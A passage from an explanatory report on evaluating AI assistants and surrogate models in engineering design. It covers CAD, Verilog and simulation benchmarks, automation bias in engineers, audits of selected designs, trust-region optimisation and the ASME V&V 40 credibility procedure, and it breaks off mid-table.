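A model's overall rank did not reliably predict its score on individual parts. On a plate with 18 internal openings, Fable 5.1 scored 0.999, while Opus 5.5 failed with both of the agent programs that ran it. On a connector with a fork at each end, the older Opus 5 scored 1.000, Opus 5.5 scored no more than 0.615, and Fable 5.1 scored 0.419. Some of this variation may be due to chance, since each combination of model and agent program had only one attempt per task. The scoring method may also contribute, because a correct shape built from different modelling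 steps can lose geometry points.

*Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (Zou, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined GPT-6 Astra in more detail on 55 cases from engineering practice. All 12 outputs it produced from text descriptions met the listed requirements, and 11 were valid solids. But some had gaps where parts should join, or drive components connected to nothing. The listed requirements did not cover these flaws.

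The results were worse when Zou and colleagues gave Astra a finished shape and asked for an editable version. It produced a parametric model in all 11 cases, but only six were valid solids, and only four of those still worked after ten changes to their dimensions. In one model, making a housing deeper closed up its holes, which an engineer who checked only the original shape would have missed.

### Reading engineering rules and drawings

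*DesignQA* (2024) contains 1,451 questions based on the 2024 rules of Formula SAE, a student racing-car competition, and on documents and CAD models from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's team. To answer them, a model must combine information from a long rule book and images, as an engineer does when checking whether a part complies.

The Formula SAE rules are public, so a newer model may have been trained on them. It may then answer from its training data instead of the supplied rule book, which is harmless until the rules change. An engineer can test for this by changing a limit in the rule book, for instance raising a minimum clearance from 30 to 35 mm, and checking whether the answer changes. An assistant that still applies 30 mm is using the version from its training data, and may do the same when given next year's rules.

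On Chen and colleagues' 40 drawing tasks, current models' average scores ranged from 8% to 85%, a much wider spread than on either kind of text task. Replacing Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 in the same agent program raised the drawing score from 63% to 85%, but raised the score for creating parts from text only from 49% to 51%. Anthropic, which develops both models, does not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether Opus 5.5 reasons better about shapes or trained on more drawings. Either would raise the drawing score, but they would have different effects on how well the model handles an unusual drawing.

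Chen and colleagues' tasks all involve single parts, so the 85% figure does not apply to assemblies. Zou and colleagues gave Astra three drawings of parts that had to fit together. One set assembled correctly, one had parts that overlapped, and the third could not be put together. Three cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they are a good reason to test assemblies separately.

### Writing hardware description code

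Chip designers describe digital circuits in languages such as Verilog. Pinckney, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems*, point out that such code is scarce on public sites and that companies keep much of their design knowledge private. The paper introduces a benchmark, CVDP, for which the chip company NVIDIA had about 35 hardware engineers write new problems and kept 783 of them. For most coding problems, a hidden test program simulates the circuit the model has written and checks its behaviour.

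The best model in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 34% of the single-answer coding problems. It passed 48% when writing a circuit from a written specification, but only 6% when writing the part of a test program that checks a circuit's output.

In early 2026, *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde, 2026) reported a pass rate of 59% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The rise from 34% overstates the progress, because the two figures appear to cover different problems. The paper's percentages match whole numbers of problems out of 302, the number *Arch* gives for five CVDP categories that exclude writing test programs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pass rate in those five categories, weighted by the number of problems, was already about 43%. CVDP had also been public for months when that paper appeared, so contamination may account for part of the remaining gain.

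In *NotSoTiny*, Ghorab and colleagues removed one module from a real chip design and asked models to rewrite it using the rest of the design. They then used a program to check whether the new module was logically equivalent to the original, which is a stricter test than simulating a few cases. Leading models of late 2025 passed only about 20% of the tasks. The models received no specification for the missing module, so if the surrounding code allows several modules, even an expert could write one that works and still fail.

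### Open-ended design scored by simulation

Most design problems have many acceptable answers, so comparing an answer with one reference can be unfair. EngDesign, a benchmark by Guo and colleagues, simulates each proposed design and checks whether it meets the requirements. It has 101 tasks in nine fields, including control systems, structures and robotics. In 2025, o3 passed on 34% of attempts, and none of the 12 models passed any task in analogue circuit design.

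*SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to newer models and more elaborate systems. In each of its 101 tasks, an agent has to build a working model of a system, such as a battery or an aircraft control system, in Simulink, a widely used simulation program. The agents could run Simulink while they worked but could not see the test conditions. The percentages below are averages over three runs of each task.

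| Model | Delivered a file | File ran | Passed basic engineering checks | Overall score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 86% | 77% | 42.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 95% | 76% | 41.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 96% | 48% | 13% | 5.0 |
| Human-prepared reference systems | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.0 |

A file that runs is therefore weak evidence of a good design, and so is resemblance to the reference system. Of 39 Opus 4.8 outputs that experts judged to be built like the reference, seven scored zero, while half of the outputs in the top-scoring quarter were built at least partly differently. The overall score is the product of up to six performance measures, so one very poor result lowers the whole score. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra might do considerably better, but *SimuVerity* did not test them.

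### Three causes of failure that look alike

An assistant may produce a bad design because it had too few similar examples in training, reasons poorly about space or numbers, or lacks information about the project. Any of these can produce the same wrong dimension. To tell them apart, engineers can change one thing at a time and rerun the task several times.

| Change to the task | Likely cause if the result improves |
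|---|---|
| Add worked examples, or ask for the same content in a common format | Missing examples |
| Let a program do the geometry or arithmetic | Weak spatial or numerical reasoning |
| Add the missing requirement or document | Missing project information |

When Zou and colleagues gave Astra images without dimensions, it often got the part's size wrong. No experiment is needed to explain these errors, because such images do not show absolute size. When they supplied the complete geometry and asked for an editable model, Astra often approximated smooth surfaces with stacks of flat-sided blocks. Missing information about the shape cannot explain this. It looks like weak spatial reasoning, but a lack of training examples is also plausible because companies rarely publish their editable CAD files. Asking for the same shape in a more common CAD format would help distinguish between these explanations.

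Guo and colleagues had people read the failed answers of three models and label the errors. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 31% of the labels were for missing engineering knowledge, 36% for breaking a stated constraint and 7% for wrong arithmetic. Missing information does not explain the constraint errors, because the task description included the constraints. The label "missing knowledge" is weaker evidence of an error's cause, because a reader can see that a model did not use a principle, but not whether the principle was in its training data.

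Yubeaton and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of missing information. On a harder set of CVDP problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passed 47.4% when the prompt included every relevant file and 42.4% when it had to find the files itself. Instructing it to read every file before starting raised the pass rate to 47.6%. The new instructions also required a plan and reduced crashes from 9.1% of runs to 1.7%, so part of the gain may not have come from reading the files.

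Project information is often missing because nobody thought to write it down. Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation*, warn that AI systems may overlook requirements that seem obvious to people and are difficult to express. Astra's unconnected drive components may be an example. Adding the requirement "every moving part must connect to the drive" would test this, since it would fix the design only if the missing requirement was the cause.

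Sometimes the software around the model causes the errors. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 17% on Chen and colleagues' drawing tasks with one agent program and 31% with another, which had a special component for passing images to the model. Engineers should therefore test the whole product they intend to use, and test it again when the developer updates the model or the software around it.

### Retrieving company documents

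Many companies connect an assistant to their own documents through *retrieval*. A program divides the documents into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an engineer asks a question, the program converts the question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and adds the text of those passages to the prompt.

Retrieval can provide a supplier's latest price or a company's design rule, neither of which the model could have learned in training. It does not help if nobody wrote the rule down, if the archive holds an old version, or if the program finds the rule but misses an exception ten pages later. To separate these failures from the model's errors in reading, engineers can ask a set of questions using retrieval, then ask them again with the correct passages pasted in. If accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, retrieval caused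 errors on about 20% of the questions, and better searching will not remove the errors on the other 10%.

### Calling a solver

A solver further widens the range of designs an assistant can analyze. If an assistant sets up a full flow simulation of a fastback, the solver calculates the flow from the equations, whether or not the language model's training data contained any fastbacks. The assistant still has to choose the right inputs and interpret the output.

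Suppose the solver correctly finds a drag force of 285 N on a car at 30 m/s in air with a density of 1.2 kg/m³. With the true frontal area of 2.2 m², the drag coefficient is

$$C_D = \frac{285}{\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.2 \times 30^2 \times 2.2} = 0.240$$

If the assistant uses 2.3 m² instead, it reports 0.229. The simulation is correct and the result looks reasonable, but the error is large enough to change which shapes reach the shortlist. The carmaker can catch many such mistakes by having the assistant simulate a familiar notchback first and comparing the result with the known figure. This check won't catch a mistake that arises only with fastbacks, such as a mesh too coarse for the flow over the long sloping tail.

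Feedback from a simulation can greatly improve an assistant's designs. On 71 EngDesign tasks, Guo and colleagues returned the evaluation results to the models and asked for a better design. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60%, though the analogue circuits still failed. This feedback came from the benchmark's own scoring program, which checked each design against the requirements. In a real project, someone has to write that check. The *SimuVerity* agents had a simulator but not the scoring program, and the best of them scored 43 out of 100. The two benchmarks use different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that knowing what to check matters as much as being able to run a simulation.

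The hardware results are consistent with this. With the basic agent program, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ran a simulation in 27% of its successful attempts and 8% of its failed ones. Simulation may have helped the model find errors, or the model may have reached that stage more often on easier problems. Additional checking tools barely changed its pass rate. GLM-4.7 compiled its code about six times per attempt and nearly always ran a simulation, yet it failed most of the problems. Zou and colleagues likewise found that when Astra checked and revised its own CAD models, the error sometimes increased from one revision to the next.

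### Stated confidence and fluent explanations

An engineer can ask an assistant how sure it is. The stated confidence is *calibrated* if, for example, 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are correct. Calibration on average can still hide poor performance on unfamiliar work.

| Type of task | Answers given with 90% confidence | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80 | 78 | 97.5% |
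| Unfamiliar | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| All | 100 | 90 | 90% |

This assistant is perfectly calibrated overall, but its confidence does not show that it is less accurate on the unfamiliar tasks. Stated confidence indicates scope only if it falls when accuracy falls. The carmaker can test this by recording the assistant's confidence on every problem in its private test set and comparing confidence with accuracy for each type of task. CVDP, EngDesign, *SimuVerity* and *Parametric CAD Bench v3* score the work produced, not stated confidence, so their results do not show whether current models would pass this test.

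A fluent answer about a circuit is also poor evidence that the same model can design one. On CVDP, GPT-4.1 scored 82% and 89% on two sets of questions about hardware code, but passed only 29% of the single-answer coding problems. Another language model graded the answers to the questions, and Pinckney and colleagues call for further checks on those grades. Even so, the gap is large enough to support this conclusion.

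Zou and colleagues report that Astra misclassified a quick-disconnect coupling, which joins two pipes and lets a user separate them easily, when it had neither web search nor a list of possible answers. In its explanation, Astra correctly identified the spring, valve stem and valve disc inside the coupling, but it concluded that the whole part was a one-way valve. It classified the same kind of case correctly when it had either web search or the list.

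Explanations are more useful as a source of claims to check. If the assistant in the drag example writes that it used a frontal area of 2.3 m², an engineer can compare this figure with the CAD model and find the mistake in a minute. If it reports only that the simulation converged with a drag coefficient of 0.229, the engineer has to open the simulation files to find the mistake.

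## How much checking front-end output needs

Checking everything a design tool produces would remove most of the reason for using it. The carmaker's surrogate screens 1,000 shapes in about five minutes, while simulating them all would take 20,000 hours of computing. Engineers who want to run very few simulations at the concept stage can defend this with an argument that has five premises:

1. Engineers will analyse every surviving design in detail later.
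2. The later analysis is independent of the tool and can detect its errors.
3. Discarding a good design by mistake costs little.
4. Correcting a mistake late costs little.
5. The tool's output stays at the front end.

Each of the five claims is partly true, and the carmaker should run its simulations in the cases where the claims fail. If all five were completely true, it could leave the surrogate's predictions almost unchecked.

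### Survivors and discards

The carmaker will run a full simulation of every shortlisted shape before it freezes the design. If the surrogate predicted a saving that does not exist, the simulation will reveal the error after 20 hours. Later analysis therefore catches most of the false winners that the optimiser's curse produces.

However, it catches errors in only one direction. If the surrogate overestimates the drag of a good shape, the carmaker discards the shape without checking it further. The project still ends with a decent car, so nobody learns that a better shape was among the 1,000.

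Some tools discard ideas even earlier. *Augmenting Engineering Design with AI* (Renji, Mathada Veera and colleagues, 2024) describes AIDA, a chatbot that asks novice designers for ideas for a sustainable washing machine. Each idea must pass three trained classifiers, which judge relevance, novelty and feasibility with accuracies of 95%, 84% and 86%. If those accuracies applied equally to good ideas and the errors were independent, a good idea would pass all three 69% of the time. Users can revise a rejected idea, but if it fails the same criterion three times, AIDA counts it as failed and ends the session.

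The feasibility figure is also hard to interpret. People wrote 575 of the 663 feasible ideas in the data, while ChatGPT wrote 475 of the roughly 550 infeasible ones. A classifier that recognised only who had written an idea would be right about 86% of the time, the accuracy Renji and colleagues report. Such a classifier would pass nearly everything a human user typed, so its errors would mostly be infeasible ideas that it accepted. Someone would have to read a sample of AIDA's decisions to find out which kind of error it makes.

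### Whether later analysis catches the errors

The best reason to rely on later analysis is that a flow solver calculates the flow around the new shape from equations, without training examples, so it will not repeat the surrogate's mistake on an unfamiliar tail.

The simulation is not a fully independent check on the surrogate. If the digital model leaves out the gaps around the wheels, both the surrogate and the simulation will give the drag of a car without gaps. The surrogate also learned from results produced by the simulation's solver, so both share any bias in the solver's turbulence model, and only a wind-tunnel test can reveal that bias.

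The people who do the later analysis also work to deadlines. Brian Neff, an engineer at the test-equipment company Liquid Instruments and a former US Air Force commander, told EEWorld that delays in flight-test programmes added up, so teams reached the testing stage already late and under pressure to finish. He added that engineers often start from an old test plan, which is fine if they can explain why each test is in it. A plan written for notchbacks, for example, may lack a test that fastbacks need.

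Engineers may also judge a design less critically once a tool has recommended it. Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025), in *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice*, tested how 90 people with engineering training, nearly all of them students, responded to imperfect suggestions. Each participant saw 30 pairs of jet-engine brackets, with their weight and deformation under load, and chose the better bracket in each pair. A second group also had to consider manufacturing time. An "optimization model" suggested an answer, but the researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance. The suggestion was right in 71% of the pairs where one bracket was better, and arbitrary in the rest, where the two were about equally good.

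| Median result | Two objectives | Three objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the suggestion when one bracket was better (a perfect judge would follow 71%) | 57% | 62% |
| Chose the better bracket | 76% | 75–76% |
| Followed an arbitrary suggestion (50% expected by chance) | 78% | 44–45% |

With two objectives, arbitrary suggestions determined most of the close choices. This matters at the concept stage, where candidates tend to be similar. Following these suggestions did no harm in this experiment because neither bracket was better. Participants who followed them more often also tended to be more accurate on the other pairs. With three objectives, the effect disappeared. Participants also under-used good advice, rejecting about a quarter of the correct suggestions. Half of the second group saw an example meant to explain each suggestion, but it made no detectable difference.

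The experiment is therefore modest evidence that engineers anchor on a tool's suggestions. It did not test whether they later analyse a suggested design less carefully. Nandy and colleagues summarise earlier studies, whose results were equally mixed. AI assistance improved drone designs by both experts and non-experts, but appeared to hurt the best teams in a task on trusses (frameworks of bars). Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* reports that designers often misjudge the AI's ability or their own, which leads to bad designs.

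Even experienced designers can rely too much on a model. In *Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design* (2025), an experienced gear designer simply took the model's top suggestion. When the model rated all the options equally, he became frustrated instead of using his own intuition. He is only one person, but his behaviour fits a broader concern. Drawing on design research, *Who's Sense is This?* (2026) argues that satisfactory early results give users a favourable view of an AI and lead them to rely on it too much.

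Better displays may not solve the problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study not specific to engineers, the AI's advice was correct in 75% of trials. With one interface, people followed 68% of the correct advice and overrode 44% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77% and overrode 35%. The interface changed how often people agreed with the AI without changing how well they told good advice from bad. A carmaker that relies on its engineers to notice doubtful drag figures should expect them to miss many.

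### What mistakes cost

Losing one good shape often does little harm. In the earlier screening example, the true savings of the 1,000 shapes had a standard deviation of 5 units (one unit is 0.001 in the drag coefficient). The best shape saves about 16 units on average, and the second best about 14.5. If the carmaker accidentally discards the best shape, it loses about 1.5 units, which is less than the surrogate's typical error.

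The loss is larger when the surrogate is wrong about a whole family of shapes. Suppose 50 of the shapes are fastbacks whose true savings have a standard deviation of 10 units. The best of them saves about 22 units on average. If the surrogate overestimates the drag of every fastback, the carmaker discards all 50 and chooses the best of the others, which saves about 16 units.

A mistake is easy to correct while the design exists only as a file. If a simulation shows that the leading shape has high drag, the carmaker takes the next one on the list. But other teams soon arrange the seats and luggage space under the chosen roofline, design the doors and glass to fit, and finally order the dies that press the body panels. After that, changing the tail requires new dies and perhaps a new rear structure. A correction that would have taken an afternoon at the concept stage can then delay the car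 by months.

### Reuse of preliminary numbers

Front-end predictions can end up in later work even if the carmaker's engineers intend to replace every surrogate figure with a simulated one. A drag coefficient of 0.231 in a spreadsheet looks the same whether it came from a surrogate or a simulation. A colleague may use the surrogate's figure to calculate the car's range and choose a battery, and a developer may later add it to the training data for the next surrogate.

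*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, preprint, 24 August 2026) describes researchers in chemistry, materials science and machine learning drifting into the same practices. They report a surrogate model's scores as results, stop searching because its confidence is high, and feed its predictions back into the search as if they were measurements.

Ma and Zhao prove that the last of these habits, treating a surrogate's predictions as measurements, can fail completely. Suppose shape A saves nothing and shape B saves 10 units, but the surrogate predicts the reverse. A program runs the surrogate repeatedly and records each prediction as a new measurement. Because the predictions are identical, the calculated error bars shrink until the program picks A with high confidence, without having run a single simulation. The proof shows that such a procedure can be certain to fail, but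 not that every use of predictions as data will fail. Ma and Zhao do not rule out methods that use predictions with error bars calibrated on real evaluations.

### A rule for when to check

The five premises fail to different degrees in different decisions, so one level of checking for the whole front end makes little sense. Engineers can instead compare the cost of a check with the loss it would prevent. A check is worth running when

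$$p \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the probability that the tool's output is wrong in a way that would change the decision, $L$ is the loss that the check would prevent, and $c$ is the cost of the check. If the check would detect only a share of such errors, the left-hand side shrinks by the same share.

Engineers seldom know $p$, but they can calculate the *break-even probability*, $c/L$, and ask whether they have evidence that the true probability is lower. The amounts below are invented.

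| Decision | Check | Cost of check | Loss if wrong | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard one notchback | One simulation | $1,000 | $20,000 | 5% |
| Develop one shape for two weeks | One simulation | $1,000 | $40,000 | 2.5% |
| Discard all the fastbacks | Five simulations | $5,000 | $500,000 | 1% |
| Release the tooling | One simulation | $1,000 | $20 million | 0.005% |
| Release the tooling | Wind-tunnel test of a prototype | $200,000 | $20 million | 1% |

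At concept choice, the rule supports discarding most notchbacks unchecked. A shape that ranks far down the list, in a part of the validity map that has passed its tests, probably has well below a 5% chance of belonging near the top. For a shape near the top, the chance of a serious error could easily exceed 2.5%, because a search favours designs whose performance the surrogate overestimates. The carmaker should therefore simulate that shape before a team spends two weeks on it. It should also simulate some fastbacks before dropping them all, since a surrogate trained on notchbacks provides no evidence that the risk is below 1%.

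At tooling release, no track record can replace the simulation. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.005% would take about 60,000 checks without a failure, according to the zero-failure rule used for the validity map. The carmaker therefore needs to simulate the exact shape it will build. It also needs the wind-tunnel test, unless it has good evidence that its simulations are wrong about fewer than one real car in 100.

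The case for light checking is sound in defining $L$ as only the loss that a check would prevent. If a simulation next month will reveal the error anyway, a check today saves a month's work, not the cost of a failed car. But nobody will simulate a shape that has been discarded, so if discarding it was a mistake, $L$ is the whole loss.

### Proposing and certifying

Ma and Zhao offer a more general way to limit the damage from bad predictions. They allow unrestricted use of predictions to *propose*, which includes choosing the next designs to try and training other models. But they allow only the use of reference evaluations to *certify*, which means deciding which design is best, when to stop searching and what performance to report.

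If engineers follow this rule and use valid error bars for the reference evaluations, their certified conclusions are correct with a chosen probability, such as 95%, however bad the surrogate is. A poor surrogate only wastes simulations. The error bars cover only random error in the reference evaluations, so a consistent bias in the solver could still lead to false conclusions.

They tested this idea on 1,152 possible settings of a machine-learning program, whose true scores they had measured in advance. A search guided by a surrogate trained on representative examples needed 94 evaluations to reach a target quality, compared with 204 for random choice. A search guided by a surrogate trained only on the worse half of the settings was slower than random choice most of the way, but every setting it recommended had still been evaluated. When they accepted this second surrogate's choice without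 evaluating it, the predicted score was 0.43 and the true score was 0.34.

### Why ranking matters more than accuracy

A surrogate that proposes designs has to put them in the right order, and the usual accuracy measures can hide a failure to do so. Ma and Zhao prove this with a simple construction. Suppose 500 designs have a true score of 1 and another 500 a score of 0. A surrogate predicts every score exactly, except that it gives one of the worthless designs 1.1. Its $R^2$ is

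$$1 - \frac{1.1^2}{1000/4} = 0.995$$

yet the design it ranks highest is one of the worst. Conversely, a surrogate that triples every score has a terrible $R^2$ and still picks a best design.

They also give the exact condition for safe selection. The surrogate's choice is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in every possible group of designs if and only if the surrogate never reverses the order of two designs whose true values differ by more than $\varepsilon$. The carmaker's surrogate would still rank the cars perfectly if it overestimated every car's value by 0.010. If it overestimated only the fastbacks by 0.010, it would still order the fastbacks correctly but would rank many of them below worse notchbacks.

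A correct ranking is enough to choose a shape, but to estimate the car's range, the carmaker also needs a correct drag figure, which should come from a simulation.

### Auditing the designs a tool selects

The ranking condition is hard to verify. Checking whether the surrogate ordered one close pair correctly takes about as many evaluations as comparing the two designs directly, so engineers gain nothing by checking decisions one at a time. They need an audit whose result covers many decisions.

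The usual audit tests randomly chosen designs, but engineers act on selected ones. Suppose the surrogate seriously overrates 1% of designs. In a group of 100, the chance that at least one of them is present is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} = 63\%$$

and in the worst case the surrogate will select it every time. A random audit would report a failure rate of 1% for a tool whose choices fail 63% of the time.

Ma and Zhao recommend testing the tool the way it will be used. Engineers draw a group of candidates, pick the design with the best performance predicted by the surrogate, run a reference evaluation on that design only, and repeat the process with new groups. A selected design fails if its true performance falls short of the prediction by more than a stated tolerance. If 59 selected designs are checked without a failure, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that the failure rate among selected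 designs is below 5% (0.95⁵⁹ is about 4.8%). At 20 hours per simulation, this takes 1,180 hours. Engineers who checked only random designs would need about 5,840 checks without a failure to guarantee the same limit for groups of 100, assuming the worst case, in which the surrogate selects a failing design whenever the group contains one.

The 59 designs have to come from 59 independent groups, so the carmaker cannot use the top 59 of its 1,000 shapes, which all come from one selection. If it divided the 1,000 shapes at random into 59 groups, each group would have only about 17 shapes, and the audit would apply to the best of 17 rather than the best of 1,000. A full audit needs many more realistic shapes, which a generative model could provide but a team of stylists usually cannot.

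Passing also does not show that the surrogate found the best design in each group. Ma and Zhao's method needs almost 6,000 evaluations to show with 95% confidence that the surrogate misses a clearly better design in at most 10% of groups of 100, and they prove that no audit can do fundamentally better. Their practical alternative is to certify a minimum level of performance. Engineers evaluate 120 selected designs and take the 12th-lowest true score as a floor. With 95% confidence, at most 20% of later selections will fall below it. A weak surrogate can still pass this audit, but its floor will be low.

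### What the tests found

The preprint's evidence comes from three sets of designs, none of them physical products, and the true score of every design was known. Two of the sets, with 1,152 and 576 members, are settings for machine-learning programs, and the third is a public benchmark of 15,625 neural-network architectures.

In the clearest result, two surrogates of the same simple type, trained by the same method for the same task, looked equally good in random audits, overrating 24.7% and 25.2% of designs. But when each selected designs from groups of 1,000, one never picked a seriously overrated design and the other always did. A good record with one surrogate is therefore poor evidence about another, even if developers built both the same way.

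Ma and Zhao compared several measures with the performance lost by choosing designs with each of 432 surrogates. An audit of the selected designs had a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 with this loss, depending on the task and the training data, while the correlation for $R^2$ was as low as 0.33. The audit's high correlation is partly expected, because an audit with thousands of rounds almost measures the loss directly. With a more realistic 120 rounds, the correlation was still 0.80 to 0.94.

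Audits of selected designs also did better than conformal limits. With 120 evaluations each, a conformal limit meant to fail for 20% of designs failed for up to 99% of selected ones, while the audited floor failed for at most 15%.

The preprint's main figure for the saving is 25-fold, from a search for architectures in the top 1% of the benchmark. Random choice needs about 100 evaluations to find one. The candidate that the surrogate ranked highest out of 100 was in the top 1% about a quarter of the time, so the search needed about four evaluations per success. On the set of 1,152 settings, the saving was 33-fold. The 25-fold figure leaves out the 200 evaluations used for training and the 120 used for the audit.

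| Top designs needed | Evaluations per design, including training and audit | Saving over random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 324 | None |
| 25 | 17 | 6-fold |
| 100 | 7 | 14-fold |
| 1,000 | 4 | 23-fold |

The saving depends on needing many good designs, having an unlimited supply of candidates and comparing the result with random choice. Ma and Zhao acknowledge that a smarter search without an audited surrogate could close part of the gap. They also prove that a surrogate saves nothing when the aim is to certify the best design on a fixed list and the designs share no known structure, because each design then needs its own evaluation.

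The carmaker has a fixed list and wants one saloon, so it should not expect a 25-fold or even a 14-fold saving. It can still benefit by changing its goal from certifying the best of 1,000 shapes, which could take 1,000 simulations, to finding one with a drag coefficient below 0.235, which lets it stop simulating at the first shape that passes. For a single project, simulating the shortlist is a better use of 1,180 hours than auditing the surrogate. An audit makes more sense for a company that will use the same version of a surrogate on dozens of projects.

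Anyone can check the proofs in the preprint, but the experiment code and data were not yet public when it appeared. Until someone repeats the tests on physical designs, the proofs are stronger evidence for the method than the size of the savings is.

### Checking while the search runs

Engineers can also check a surrogate during an optimisation and adjust how far they rely on it. In 1998, Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues, in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, adapted a standard optimisation method for this purpose. The search may use the approximate model only within a certain distance of the current design, called the *trust region*. After each step, the engineers run a full simulation and calculate

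$$r = \frac{\text{actual improvement}}{\text{predicted improvement}}$$

With typical limits, the region shrinks if $r$ is below 0.10 and grows if $r$ is above 0.75. Suppose the current car has a simulated drag coefficient of 0.250 and the surrogate predicts 0.240 for the next one.

| Simulated drag of the new car | $r$ | New car accepted? | Trust region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.242 | 0.8 | Yes | Grows |
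| 0.245 | 0.5 | Yes | Stays at the length of the last step |
| 0.2495 | 0.05 | Yes, as a slight improvement | Shrinks |
| 0.252 | −0.2 | No | Shrinks |

If the drag falls further than predicted, the region still grows. The prediction was inaccurate, but the method only needs the surrogate to find improvements.

For smooth problems without constraints, Alexandrov and colleagues show that the search converges to a design where small changes no longer reduce the simulated drag. The guarantee requires the surrogate to match both the simulated value and its gradient at the current design. A neural network does not normally do this by itself, but developers can make it match by multiplying its prediction by a correction factor fitted at that point. The solver then has to supply gradients, which takes extra computing. Alexandrov's companion paper, *On Managing the Use of Surrogates in General Nonlinear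 Optimization and MDO*, extends the approach to problems with constraints and several engineering disciplines.

A trust-region search needs no advance audit, because it tests the surrogate at every step and relies on it less as soon as a prediction is bad. Like Ma and Zhao's rule, it accepts a design only on the evidence of a reference evaluation. However, the simulations have to run one after another, so 30 steps of 20 hours each would take 25 days. The search also collects evidence only along its own path, so if it starts from a notchback, it will probably end at a better notchback and provide no evidence about fastbacks. It therefore suits refining a chosen shape better than choosing among 1,000 different ones.

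### Sampling the rejected designs

Audits of selected designs find overrated ones, and a trust-region search corrects them, but neither finds the good designs that a screening rejected. To find those, the carmaker has to simulate some of its rejects. Ma and Zhao come close to this with an audit that compares each selected design with a new one drawn at random and counts how often the random one is clearly better. Each round takes two evaluations.

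A small random sample is unlikely to find a rare excellent shape. If five of 900 rejected shapes were better than everything on the shortlist, simulating 30 of the 900 at random would have only about a 16% chance of finding any of them. But a small sample can reveal that the surrogate is biased for a whole family of shapes. Suppose it overestimates the drag of fastbacks by 10 units on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The average error for five simulated fastbacks would then usually be between about 7 and 13 units, so the bias would be obvious.

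The carmaker should therefore draw a few rejected designs at random from each body style, not 15 from the whole list. It can add some that narrowly missed the shortlist, since a small error could have excluded them, and some that a warning signal flagged. It should calculate the average error only from the random ones, because the others are not typical. If the sample shows a bias, the engineers can correct the predictions for that body style and screen its designs again, provided they kept the rejected files.

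### Whether checking becomes the bottleneck

Neff warned in the EEWorld interview that if engineers generate designs ten times faster but verify them as before, they only move the bottleneck or make it worse. He suggested using the time saved on routine work for verification, and using AI to propose operating conditions and failure scenarios that engineers have overlooked.

This much checking is practical for the carmaker. Mapping three body styles at one speed takes at most 90 simulations, checking a shortlist of 20 takes another 20, and checking five rejects from each body style takes 15. These 125 simulations at most would take 2,500 hours of computing, an eighth of the time needed to simulate all 1,000 shapes, or about ten days if the carmaker can run ten at once. The same number of checks would still be reasonable for 10,000 shapes, provided the new shapes were of the same kinds and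 the shortlist did not grow. The number of checks depends mainly on how many families and decisions there are, not on how many candidates the tool can process.

Work that needs a person's attention grows faster. If an engineer spends two hours reviewing the setup and results of each variant, the increase from 17 to 56 variants that SimScale claims would raise the review time from 34 hours to 112. Physical tests are even harder to speed up, because someone has to build each prototype.

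Neff proposes treating an AI system like a new engineer, checking its work closely at first and gradually less over thousands of successful applications. The comparison works for one fixed version of a tool on one kind of task. Retraining a surrogate may make it worse at tasks it used to do well, which rarely happens when an engineer learns a new skill. The carmaker can relax its checks on notchbacks after a long run of good results, but it should restore them as soon as it installs a new version.

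## Standards, stated limits and the engineer's responsibility

The carmaker can decide for itself how many simulations to run before it discards a shape. But when engineers have to justify a predicted drag figure to someone outside the project, such as an approval authority, they need an agreed way to show that their evidence is good enough. Standards bodies and regulators have written several procedures for this. Like the cost-based checking rule, most require more evidence for a tool when a wrong answer would have more serious consequences.

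### ASME V&V 40 step by step

The best-known procedure is V&V 40, a standard the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018 for judging whether a computer model is credible enough to support a decision about a medical device, such as a stent or a heart valve. ASME's *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)* includes it alongside standards for solid mechanics and fluid dynamics, which cover how to verify and validate a model. Engineers use V&V 40 to work out how much verification and validation a particular use requires.

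1. They state the *question of interest*, which is the decision they have to make. For a stent, it might be whether the metal will survive ten years of heartbeats without cracking.
2. They define the *context of use*: what the model will calculate, for which designs and conditions, and what other evidence they will have.
3. They assess *model risk*, which combines two judgements. *Model influence* is how much the decision depends on the model compared with the other evidence. *Decision consequence* is how much harm a wrong decision could do.
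4. They set a goal for each of 13 credibility factors. These cover the software, the numerical error, the model's form and inputs, the physical tests used for comparison, and how relevant those tests are to the context of use. The higher the model risk, the more rigorous the goals.
5. They do the work and compare the results with the goals. If the evidence falls short, they can collect more, improve the model, narrow the context of use or give the model less influence.

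The comparison between model and test can range in rigour from plotting two curves together and judging them by eye to calculating the difference along with the uncertainty of both. V&V 40 sets no number of tests and no error limit, so two competent teams can choose different goals for the same device. But it does let a reviewer see each goal, and the reason for it, separately from the results.

### One surrogate in two contexts of use

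The steps in V&V 40 fit the carmaker's surrogate well, although the standard does not apply to cars. The carmaker might first use the surrogate to screen shapes and later want an authority to accept the surrogate's prediction for the finished car.

| Step | Concept filter | Sole evidence for approval |
|---|---|---|
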